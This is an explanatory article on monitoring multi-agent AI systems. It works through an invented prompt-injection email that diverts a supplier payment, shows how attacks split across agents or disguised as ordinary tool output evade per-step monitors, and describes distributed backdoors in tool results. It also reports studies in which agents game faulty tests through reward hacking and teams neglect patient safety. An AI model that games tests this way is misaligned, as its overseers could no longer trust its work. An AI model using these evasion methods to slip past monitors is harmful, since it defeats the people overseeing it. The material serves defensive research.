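# Observability in multi-agent AI systems and the detection of attacks

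## What does it mean to observe a system of AI agents?

Observability is how well someone outside a system can work out what is happening inside it from its records and outputs. The term comes from control engineering, and software engineers later applied it to large networks of programs. It now matters for AI because companies have begun to give work to groups of AI agents that exchange messages, share stored notes and act on real accounts and databases. An attacker who compromises one agent can act through the others. Each agent may then appear to be doing its ordinary job, so operators may have a full log from every agent and still miss the attack.

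### Agents and their arrangements

An *agent* is an AI model, now usually a large language model, that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) formally defines an agent as a language model that does the reasoning, a set of possible actions, an internal memory, and a rule π that turns the history so far, h, into the next action. The actions are *tool calls*, which are requests to other software, such as a web search or a database query. At each step, the agent chooses an action a = π(h), its surroundings return an observation o, and the system appends the pair (a, o) to h. When h becomes too long for the model to take in, the system cuts it down. Anything an agent reads at one step can therefore shape all its later actions, and by then its memory may no longer contain that text.

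A *multi-agent system* is two or more agents that affect one another. They do so through *channels*: messages, shared memory, tool results, or the running of code. Shared memory, a store that several agents can read and write, is easy to overlook as a channel because no agent sends anything through it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term *stigmergy* for agents changing a shared state that other agents then observe. Biologists coined the term for insects that coordinate through the marks they leave behind. For example, one agent can write a note in the morning and another can act on it in the afternoon, with no message between them.

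Most designs use a *coordinator* (or orchestrator), which splits the user's request into subtasks, assigns them to specialized workers, tracks their progress and decides when to stop. *InconLens* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing inconsistent agent behavior, lists this among the most widely used arrangements. For larger projects, designers stack coordinators into a hierarchy. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) describes top-level managers directing mid-level managers, who direct teams of workers. In a peer-to-peer arrangement, any agent may address any other without going through a coordinator. Kim and colleagues tested a hybrid that has a central coordinator and some direct links between workers.

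Whether agents work in a supervised hierarchy or as peers affects what an overseer can see. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that a hierarchy makes oversight tractable because it puts responsibility in identifiable places, whereas peer-to-peer work is harder to audit. They argue from architecture and did not run a comparison, but the reasoning is plausible, since a coordinator's messages give a compact summary of the whole run. However, the coordinator knows only what its workers report, which may be very little. Under A2A, a protocol by which one agent asks another to do work, agents need not reveal their plans, tools or prompts. In Xiong and colleagues' example, a coordinator delegates a financial risk assessment and gets back the answer "Low Risk". The protocol gives it no way to demand a record of which data the other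 agent analyzed.

### Observability in control theory

Kalman defined observability precisely in his 1960 paper *On the General Theory of Control Systems*. He defined the *state* of a system as the smallest set of numbers one must know at a given moment to predict the system's later behavior. Its *outputs* are the quantities one can measure directly. A system is completely observable if measuring its outputs over some finite time is enough to determine its entire state.

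Two leaking water tanks show how a system can fail this test. Each tank loses half its water every hour, and a single gauge measures the total. If the gauge reads 12 liters, then 6, then 3, the tanks may have started with 6 liters each, or with 11 and 1, because both cases produce the same readings forever. Now suppose the second tank loses three quarters of its water every hour instead, and the gauge reads 12 and then 5. If x and y are the starting amounts, then x + y = 12 and x/2 + y/4 = 5, and the only solution is 8 liters in the first tank and 4 in the second. The same gauge is therefore enough to determine the state of the second system but not the first.

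Kalman also proved that in systems of this kind (linear ones with fixed equations and readings at regular intervals), if one further reading adds nothing new, no later reading will either. With the first pair of tanks, the second reading is always half the first, so neither it nor any later reading adds information. Learning more about the tanks requires a different gauge.

Behavior that observers cannot see can still be harmful. Gilbert (1963) pointed out that an unobservable system has modes of behavior that cannot be detected by measuring its available outputs. Kalman's *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) showed that for some systems whose equations vary over time, the same observed response fits both a stable system and an unstable one.

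Agents built on language models are not linear systems, and nobody can write down their state as a short list of numbers, so the theorems do not apply to them. But we can still ask the underlying question of whether two different histories, one innocent and one not, could have left the same records. If they could, no analysis of those records alone can tell the two histories apart.

### Logs, measurements and traces

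Software engineers use "observability" more loosely. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for collecting records from software, defines it as the ability to ask questions about a system from outside without knowing its inner workings, including questions about problems nobody foresaw. The data a running system emits for this purpose is its *telemetry*. A *log* is a series of timestamped messages. A *metric* is a number aggregated over time, such as an error rate. A *span* records one operation, with its start, duration and some descriptive labels, and a *trace* joins all the spans from a single request. According to OpenTelemetry, logs alone are rarely enough because they usually lack context, such as where a call came from.

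Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, trace a minimal system of two agents, a planner and a coder. One span covers the whole session. Inside it, a span for the planning phase contains the planner's step, which contains a call to the language model. Two spans then mark the message to the coder, one for sending and one for receiving, and the coding phase follows with its own step and model call. The labels on the message spans identify the sender, the recipient and the message, so a reader can follow the handoff. Real runs are longer, and *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports tens to a few hundred spans for a typical run and 64 for a representative one. *Agent System Operations* (2026) points out that conventional services call one another in forms that programmers largely fixed in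 advance, while agents generate their inputs and outputs as they go, so an agent trace has to keep what the agents actually wrote.

A company can collect a lot of this data and still observe its system poorly. One reason is that the usual health signals can show that a system is running without showing that it works correctly. In OpenTelemetry's example, a web shop may be up 100% of the time and yet fail to put the right shoes in the cart. This gap is wider with agents. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) warns that a web service's success status code is no evidence that an agent's answer is correct. The paper also describes how a failure can appear long after its cause, as when an out-of-date memory record at step 3 leads to an error at step 18. It adds that standard spans do not record how up to date a memory was or where a piece of reasoning came from.

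The records may also be stored in separate places. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes agents that help staff monitor other software. Five of them each keep a separate log of their own model and tool calls, so anyone who wants to follow a request from one agent to the next must first join the logs. The designers know that passing a common trace identifier with each message would fix this. Their system lacks one even though it was built for observability, which suggests that such gaps arise easily.

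### An invented purchasing system

In this invented example, a company buys parts from several hundred suppliers and leaves the routine work to four agents. A coordinator assigns tasks, an email agent reads suppliers' emails, a database agent maintains the supplier records, and a payment agent pays invoices. All four share a memory.

On Monday an email arrives that appears to be from a known supplier about delivery dates. It also contains an instruction to record a new bank account for the supplier. This is a *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone plants text in material that an agent reads so that the agent treats the text as an instruction. It works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text. The email agent writes the new account into the shared memory, the database agent updates the supplier's record, and on Wednesday the company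 pays a genuine invoice into the attacker's account.

| When | Agent | Entry in its own log | Why the entry looks normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:12 | Email agent | Read supplier email on delivery dates; saved summary and new bank details to shared memory | Summarizing supplier emails is its job, and suppliers do change banks |
| Monday, 9:13 | Coordinator | Found new supplier details in memory; sent update task to database agent | It passes on such updates every day |
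| Monday, 9:14 | Database agent | Changed one field in one supplier record | The task came from the coordinator, and the account number has a valid format |
| Wednesday, 10:00 | Coordinator | Started the scheduled payment run | The run takes place every Wednesday |
| Wednesday, 10:02 | Payment agent | Paid an invoice of €18,400 to the account on record | The supplier, the invoice and the amount are all genuine, and the account matches the record |

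No tool returned an error and no agent exceeded its permissions. If the supplier really had changed banks and said so in its email, the five log entries would be identical. In Kalman's terms, the logs do not determine the part of the state that matters, which is where the bank details came from and whether anyone with the authority to change them did so. Finer timestamps or a chart of database updates would not determine it either, because they would only add more of the same kind of information.

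If the email agent's log had kept the full text of the email, the two histories would differ in one place. But an investigator starting from Wednesday's payment would have no obvious way to find that difference. The payment run is a new request, so it starts a new trace that contains no spans from Monday. Only the stored account number connects the two days. Such connections are harder to follow in systems with more agents, though a tracing standard can preserve some of them.

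### Situational awareness

Observability is a property of a system and its records, but defenders also need *situational awareness*, which concerns what they themselves know. (AI safety researchers also use this phrase for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances.) The standard account, from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. The glossary of the US standards institute NIST lists a version for computer security, in which the defender perceives the organization's security posture and the threats around it, understands the two together as risk, and projects their status into the near future.

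In an attack on agents, perceiving means detecting it. For example, a person or program notices on Monday that a supplier's account number changed minutes after an email arrived. Understanding means grasping the context, here that the change came from a sentence in an outside email and that no employee approved it. Projecting means judging the impact. Payments for Wednesday's invoice and every later one will go to the wrong account, and any other agent that reads the note in shared memory may spread the false details.

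The levels do not always occur together. A rule that flags every change of bank details would have caught this one, but if forty suppliers change banks in a normal month, the staff receive forty-one alerts and understand none of them any better. In the opposite case, the company understands that something went wrong when the real supplier telephones on Friday to ask for its money. By then it is too late to stop the payment, and the company does not know how many other records the attacker altered.

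### How to score a detector

Most of the experimental work concerns the first level and reports its results in a few standard measures. The *detection rate* is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose a company's agents complete 1,010 runs in a week, 10 of which contain an attack, and a detector flags 9 of the attacks and 50 of the 1,000 harmless runs. Its detection rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 5%, but only 9 of the 59 alarms that staff must investigate, about 15%, are real. If attacks were rarer and both rates stayed the same, an even smaller share of the alarms would be real.

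Many detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. *AUROC* measures how well the scores separate attacks from harmless runs without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless run. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless runs score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC may still be unusable, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would raise more alarms than the staff could handle.

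A detector's false-alarm rate means little unless one knows whether it is measured per span or per run. Suppose a detector checks each span separately and wrongly flags 1% of harmless spans. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run of 64 spans is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%.

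## Why does the view get worse as agents are added?

The invented purchasing system has only four agents, yet its logs are not enough to determine where a bank account number came from. Adding agents makes such questions harder to answer for six reasons. There are more links to watch and more false alarms to check. Averages hide a single bad agent, and summaries drop the origin of information. Notes in memory take effect long after an agent wrote them, and the same request rarely takes the same path twice.

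### More links and more false alarms

If each of n agents can affect each of the n − 1 others through all four kinds of channel, the system has 4n(n − 1) directed links. Five agents have 80 links and fifty have 9,800, more than a hundred times as many. If a company keeps one log per agent, none of the fifty logs describes a link as a whole.

Few real systems connect every pair of agents in every way. If 49 workers exchange messages only with a coordinator, there are 98 one-way message links. But if all 50 agents can read and write one shared memory, that memory adds 2,450 links. Influence can also travel through intermediaries. In a fully connected group of 5 agents, there are 16 routes from one agent to another over a single channel that don't pass through any agent twice. In a group of 10, there are 109,601. An investigator who has no records of the links cannot rule out any of these routes.

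Adding agents also usually increases the number of false alarms. If 20 agents each take 100 steps in a run, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, it raises about 20 × 100 × 0.01 = 20 false alarms per run. If staff need five minutes to check each one, a single harmless run takes 100 minutes to review. Getting down to one false alarm per run would require an error rate of 0.05%, and a threshold that strict would usually let more attacks through. The total depends on the number of steps, so 20 agents that divided one agent's 100 steps between them would still cause only about one false alarm. But companies usually add agents to get more work done, and coordinating them takes extra steps.

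Requests for human approval can multiply in the same way. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a workflow in which five agents turn one operation into five approval requests, until the reviewer starts approving them without reading. The paper's list of threats was generated by prompting AI and then reviewed by an expert, so it shows what could plausibly go wrong but not how often it does. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises a similar concern about institutions, which were designed on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough. It suggests that the volume of interaction between agents could come to exceed the volume involving people.

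### Averages that hide a single agent

An operator with too many alarms may prefer a chart of the team's average behavior, such as the average number of database queries per agent. Suppose query counts vary from agent to agent with standard deviation σ, and an attack raises the count of one of 20 agents by 4σ. The change would be obvious on that agent's own chart, but the team average rises by only 4σ/20 = 0.2σ. The average of 20 independent agents has a standard deviation of σ/√20, or about 0.22σ, so the attack moves it by only about 0.9 standard deviations. If the counts follow a normal distribution, the average moves at least that far in either direction by chance more than a third of the time.

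If one of n agents deviates by d standard deviations, the average moves by d/√n of its own standard deviations. An attack that shifts one agent by 4 standard deviations would therefore move the average by 1.8 with 5 agents and by 0.4 with 100. This assumes that the agents vary independently, which is optimistic. Agents that share a model and a workload tend to be busy or quiet at the same times, which makes the average noisier. With 20 agents and a correlation of 0.3 between any two of them, the same attack moves the average by only 0.35 standard deviations. Charting each agent separately would avoid the problem but bring back the false alarms.

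### Lost origins and delayed effects

In the purchasing example, the email agent's note in shared memory is a short, accurate summary, but it omits that the account number came from an outsider. To the coordinator, it looks like information from another agent.

*SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, describes a general pattern: a run can become unsafe even when every exchange is valid on its own, because a summary or delegation drops the origin, purpose or authority that a later decision needs. Hand-offs also leave agents without context that a single agent doing the whole task would have. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if one agent prepares a tool's inputs from untrusted data and another runs the tool, the agent running it lacks the context to check those inputs.

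*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment on how much information is lost when text is repeatedly rewritten. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles and tried to answer the questions from the latest version. It answered about 96% correctly at first and under 60% after the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite lost roughly 6%, little enough that each version could pass for a faithful copy of the one before. These models are old, and current ones would probably lose less. The test also didn't measure whether the rewrites preserved the sources of the facts, which may well disappear faster than the facts because a summary can easily be correct without naming its sources.

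Memory adds a delay between a cause and its effect. Yang and colleagues note that influence in a shared store can outlast the interaction that put it there, and can remain even after someone removes the original source. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that some agents now respond to events as well as messages. An attacker can plant an instruction that stays dormant until a condition is met, and a monitor that reads only conversations may never encounter it. The number of possible causes grows with the number of agents and the length of the delay. If 20 agents each write ten notes a day and the system keeps notes for 30 days, an investigator looking into a payment made today has 6,000 notes to consider.

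### No two runs alike

Many security tools learn what is normal and flag departures from it. This works well for conventional software, which usually handles the same request the same way. But language models choose their words partly at random, and a coordinator may split the same task differently from one run to the next. Agents working at the same time may also read and write shared notes in a different order. If a coordinator makes ten decisions in a run and has three reasonable options for each, the run can take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths. A company with a thousand past runs has seen less than 2% of them, so a rule that flags every new path would flag most harmless runs.

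Minor changes in a multi-agent system can also cascade into large changes in behavior, which makes debugging difficult. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs* lists this among the lessons from a research system in which a lead agent assigns work to others. Nguyen and colleagues argue that most security frameworks still assume predictable control flow. Of the nine kinds of threat they examined, the frameworks covered unpredictability least.

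Operators can still build baselines from coarser features, such as which tools an agent uses or how much data it sends out. These features vary less than the exact path, but they also contain less of the detail that would distinguish an attack. The attack in the purchasing example would not have stood out on these features, because it used the usual tools in the usual amounts.

### Safe agents in an unsafe system

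Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that checking each agent thoroughly before it joins cannot make up for a poor view of the whole system, because security in multi-agent systems is *non-compositional*, meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. They give four causes: agents hold different information, networks amplify small disturbances, a group can act in ways that no member does, and the shared state that lets agents cooperate also gives attackers a way in.

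*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses a very small example to prove that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose that anyone with capabilities u₁ and u₂ can reach a forbidden capability f. An agent with only u₁ cannot reach f, and neither can an agent with only u₂, so both pass a safety check, but together they can reach it. For instance, u₁ might be reading customer records, u₂ sending email to outsiders, and f leaking the records. A map that records only which capabilities lead to others on their own cannot represent this danger, because neither u₁ nor u₂ leads to f by itself.

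Spera found such joint requirements in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from public tests in which AI systems used several tools. Most tasks that need two tools are harmless, so this figure does not measure how many runs were dangerous. Spera, who works for an AI company and has a provisional patent on the method, acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades.

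*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about lists of approved agents. Suppose that among four agents, A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂, only two pairs are dangerous, A₁ with B₁ and A₂ with B₂. A₁ is safe with B₂, and A₂ is safe with B₁, so each agent seems safe to approve. But a list of all four also permits the two dangerous pairs.

These arguments show that checks on individual agents cannot guarantee a safe system, but not that safe agents usually combine badly or that nobody can check a combination. In Spera's model, a computer can quickly work out everything a group of agents can reach if it has a complete list of the rules by which capabilities combine. No one has such a list for agents that communicate in ordinary language and can write their own code. A monitor that read every agent's context would help, according to *Pandora's Toolbox Or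 Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, but agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safety mechanisms.

### Testing whether interaction matters

A multi-agent system can fail for reasons unrelated to having several agents. The email in the purchasing example might fool a single agent just as easily. Yang and colleagues propose testing for this by removing the relation between the agents, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and comparing the results. The company could do this by giving one agent all four jobs and all the tools, then sending it the same email many times.

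| Role of interaction | What happens without it | In the purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The failure stays much the same | The single agent pays the attacker just as often |
| Amplified | The failure is rarer or does less damage | The single agent pays less often |
| Caused by composition | The failure disappears | The single agent connects the payment with the email and never pays |
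| Inherently multi-agent | The comparison makes no sense | Two agents collude to approve false invoices |

Failures like collusion need at least two agents, so to test for them researchers have to keep the group and change how the agents are connected, for example by cutting one link. If the failure is instead inherited from a single agent, the company should make its email agent harder to fool, and better monitoring of the links would add little.

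Researchers seldom test how much the extra agents contribute to a failure. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 21 study failures that a single agent could also suffer, but only 6 compare the system with a single agent. Thirty-six study failures that have no single-agent equivalent, and 12 vary the relation between agents that is being studied. (Some works study both kinds of failure.) Twenty works examine full traces, but only one presents an explicit graph of which events depended on which. Much of the literature therefore shows that multi-agent systems fail under attack without showing that the extra agents made things worse. Yang and colleagues also note that the same arrangement can raise the risk in one setting and lower it in another.

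### Teams that leave safety to someone else

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on the same programming job. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, and all nine agents ran on the same model. The study tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement. None of the runs involved an attacker.

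In the main task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to make the program catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but these goals conflict. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice, and the researchers measured the share of cases the finished program caught.

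Teams sacrificed patients more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. An operator therefore cannot predict a team's behavior from its model's capability, or from how a team using the same model did on another task.

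The researchers suspected *diffusion of responsibility*, in which bystanders each leave it to others to help. They had another model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the assembled program on real data, seen that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams tested less. When they did see harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Across all five models, single agents' programs caught a share of cases 24 percentage points higher than the teams' programs did. When the analysis controlled for these three behaviors, the difference fell to 4 points.

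A record can contain only what some part of the system observed. On average, an agent saw evidence of harm in 27% of the ordinary teams' runs on the sepsis task and 7% on the news task. In the other runs, an operator could have read all nine transcripts and still have needed to test the finished program to find the failure. An attack whose effects appear only in the combined result would probably go unnoticed for the same reason.

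Srinivasan and colleagues also tried several remedies. The table gives each remedy's average improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points, for the share of sepsis cases caught and the share of recommended articles free of misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | +12.5 (could be chance) | +4.3 |
| Safety document written by the manager | +15.2 | +5.3 |
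| One coder named as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (could be chance) |
| Safety document and safety lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| A single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and was allowed to change any file. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. Reviews by dedicated reviewers, the other coders or the manager did not reliably help either, even when the researchers asked the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

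The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the arrangements caused the differences between them. The explanation for those differences is less certain, because the agents decided whether to test anything. On the news task, testing, seeing harm and trying to fix it explained only 16% of the gap, and even that could be due to chance. The study covers only Claude models.

### Cheating that spreads through a group

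*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines how agents respond to one another's cheating on tests. It does not cover attacks by outsiders, but it shows that how an agent behaves on its own is a poor predictor of how it behaves in a group.

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round, mostly using one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Vaid instructed agents not to use workarounds and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

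Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 33% cheated in the first round of teamwork, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did. In Yang and colleagues' terms, this early cheating was inherited, because it came from the wording and not from having teammates.

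Teammates affected whether an agent cheated once it could see their work. When the shared record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats in the record still cheated. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

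The effect has exceptions. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, so other kinds of misbehavior may spread differently or not at all.

The gap between 7% and 94% makes it hard to set a baseline for a monitor that looks for unusual behavior. If operators set it by watching agents work alone, the monitor will raise an alarm for nearly every member of a group that has seen a cheat accepted, even though no attacker has compromised any of them. Setting it by watching that group instead makes cheating part of the baseline, so the monitor stops flagging it.

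### More agents as witnesses

More agents could also improve the view. Each hand-off produces a message that a monitor can record and check, whereas a single agent may read an email and then pay an invoice without recording anything in between. Additional agents could also help to monitor one another, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues accept that this could make a multi-agent system more robust than a single agent.

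In an experiment by Peigné and colleagues, seven agents ran a simulated chemical laboratory, and malicious instructions entered through one of them. With no defense, the laboratory avoided an explosion in 76.7% of runs. That figure rose to 83.3% when the researchers gave each agent a false memory of having refused such an instruction, and to 90.0% when the memory also included warning the other agents. The agents still accepted about 87% of unusual but harmless requests, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything.

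Vaid's experiments suggest that a warning's effect depends on where it is posted and whether the system has already accepted the cheat. When the record did not mark a teammate's cheat as accepted or rejected, 54 of 84 agents cheated without a warning, and 18 of 84 cheated after an honest agent posted one in the team chat. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, with 82% of agents still cheating after one, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. A warning made almost no difference when an honest agent left it above its own code in the shared record instead of in the chat.

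Additional checks help only if they miss different attacks. Three independent checks that each miss half of all attacks will together miss one in eight, but three that use the same model and miss the same attacks will still miss half. Adding checks can also increase false alarms. Three independent checks that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless cases will together flag about 14%. The reviewers in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams ran on the same model as the coders they reviewed, which may be one reason they added so little.

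Adding agents improves the view when they judge independently, when their warnings arrive before the system accepts the bad work, and when one of them has the authority to act on the whole system. At least one agent must also see something that looks wrong, and an attacker can try to prevent this by splitting a harmful instruction among several agents.

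## How does an attack split among several agents get past checks on each step?

A *per-step check* judges one message or action at a time and raises an alarm if that item looks suspicious enough. An attacker can avoid the alarm by dividing the attack among several agents so that each shows only a small part of it.

### Four weak signals

Suppose a monitor scores how unusual each of four agents' behavior is, and harmless scores follow a normal distribution. An attack raises all four scores by one standard deviation. If each agent's check has a 1% false-alarm rate, its threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average. An attacked agent's score crosses that threshold only if random variation adds at least another 1.33, which happens about 9% of the time. The chance that at least one check catches the attack is 1 − (1 − 0.092)⁴, or about 32%. The chance of at least one false alarm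 in a harmless run is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%.

Now suppose the monitor adds the four scores and checks the total. Random variations partly cancel out, so the total has a standard deviation of only √4 = 2. The attack raises the total by 4, or two standard deviations. With a threshold that gives the same 3.9% false-alarm rate, this check catches about 60% of attacks.

The next table shows what happens when the attacker splits the same total effect, 4 standard deviations, in different ways. The false-alarm rate is 3.9% in every case.

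| Effect on the four agents | Caught by separate checks | Caught by a check on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 on one agent | 95% | 60% |
| 2 on each of two agents | 61% | 60% |
| 1 on each of four agents | 32% | 60% |

Splitting the attack four ways cuts the attacker's risk of detection from 95% to 32% when each agent is checked separately. A check on the sum across agents is equally likely to catch every version, but it is worse than separate checks when one agent shows the whole effect, just as a team average hides a single bad agent. A defender can run both kinds of check, with a stricter threshold for each to limit false alarms.

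### When the signals are not independent

These calculations assume that the four harmless scores vary independently, but scores from agents that share a model or a workload are often correlated. If the correlation between any two scores is 0.3, the standard deviation of the sum rises from 2 to about 2.8. At the old threshold, the false alarm rate then rises from 3.9% to 10% of harmless runs. Raising the threshold to bring the rate back to 3.9% cuts detection from 60% to 38%.

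Agents' votes also stop being independent evidence once the agents have communicated, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns. If three agents repeat what a fourth told them, a monitor that treats all four votes as independent counts one opinion four times.

Correlation between checks also changes how many runs have at least one false alarm. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, show that if each of K checks has false-alarm rate α, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm in a run is at most Kα. This chance equals 1 − (1 − α)ᴷ if the false alarms are independent, and is lower if they tend to occur in the same runs.

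An experiment in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) suggests how large this effect can be. One agent pressed another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, while a detector read the second agent's internal activations before each reply to predict whether it was about to give in. In episodes where the second agent never gave in, the detector checked a median of 23 replies. If false alarms had been independent and occurred at the intended rate of 5% per reply, about 69% of these episodes would have had at least one. In the experiment 59% did, so the alarms clustered, but most harmless episodes still had at least one.

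The defender must also decide which scores to add up. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes attacks in which every second request is harmless and unrelated to the attack. If a monitor adds the scores of four such harmless requests to the four in the example, the attack still raises the total by 4, but the total's standard deviation grows to √8 ≈ 2.8, and detection falls from 60% to about 37%. Detectors that model influence between agents can help the defender choose which steps to combine, but the choice is harder when the attacked agents share no task.

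### Adding up evidence over time

A monitor can also add up evidence from successive steps. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) does this with a *CUSUM*, a running total that engineers use to detect small but lasting changes. At each step, the monitor adds the new score x, subtracts a fixed allowance k, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

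With k = 0.5, each harmless step lowers the total by 0.5 on average. A step whose signal an attack has raised by one standard deviation adds 0.5 on average, so the total passes 5 after about ten such steps, even if none would set off an alarm alone. The paper's monitor keeps a separate total for each kind of signal so that a change in only one isn't diluted.

Checking after every step increases the risk of a false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a test called E-valuator that limits this risk. After each step, it calculates how many times more probable the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. It raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α, so the chance of a false alarm during a successful run is at most α, however long the run lasts.

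This guarantee slows the detection of attacks. For a 1% limit, the ratio must reach 100. A score that an attack has raised by one standard deviation typically multiplies the ratio by about 1.65, so four such scores bring it to only about 7, and reaching 100 takes about nine. The test also requires knowing how scores are distributed in both kinds of run. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, nobody has yet worked out how to build such tests for runs in which the agents' own actions generate the evidence.

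### Fragments that look harmless

Adding up scores cannot help if the attack leaves each score unchanged. Hu and Wang prove a limit based on *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distance between attack fragments and harmless messages is at most ε, then the detection rate of any check on a single fragment exceeds its false-alarm rate by at most ε. With ε = 2% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best possible check catches at most 3% of fragments. If each attack is split into four fragments, running the check on all four catches at most 12% of attacks.

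This limit does not apply to a monitor that examines the fragments together. Suppose two agents each post a 0 or a 1, equally often. In harmless runs the two digits are unrelated, while in attacks they always match. Checking either digit alone cannot detect an attack, but after ten pairs a monitor can flag every run in which all the pairs match. This catches every attack and gives a false alarm in 1 of 1,024 harmless runs on average.

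Splitting an attack hides it from checks on each step only if the fragments also look ordinary. Hu and Wang tested this with a detector supplied with AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. When they only split the attack, the detector had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84 on individual steps. When they also made every fragment resemble ordinary tool output, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, no better than chance. A check on whether the fragments could fit together into one object scored a perfect 1.

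Attackers can split an attack without hiding computer code. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks, each divided so that no subtask contains both the capability and the details that make the task harmful. Its designers used three safety models to check that each subtask seemed harmless when seen without the rest of the task.

### Detecting a divided attack during a run

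*Collaborative Shadows* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack that splits a *backdoor*, a hidden means of making a system do what an attacker wants, among the tools of several agents. Each part does nothing on its own. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this attack in a closed test system to measure how early a monitor could detect it.

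In their system, a manager agent divides the user's task among three specialists that work at the same time. The specialists query a database of employees, projects and salaries in one environment, and use weather, news and geography tools in the other. Some tools secretly add an encrypted fragment of a program to their genuine results. The agents ignore the fragments and carry on with the task, but the fragments stay in their memory. After the agents finish, an outside program controlled by the attacker tries to reassemble four fragments and run the result, which was harmless in the test.

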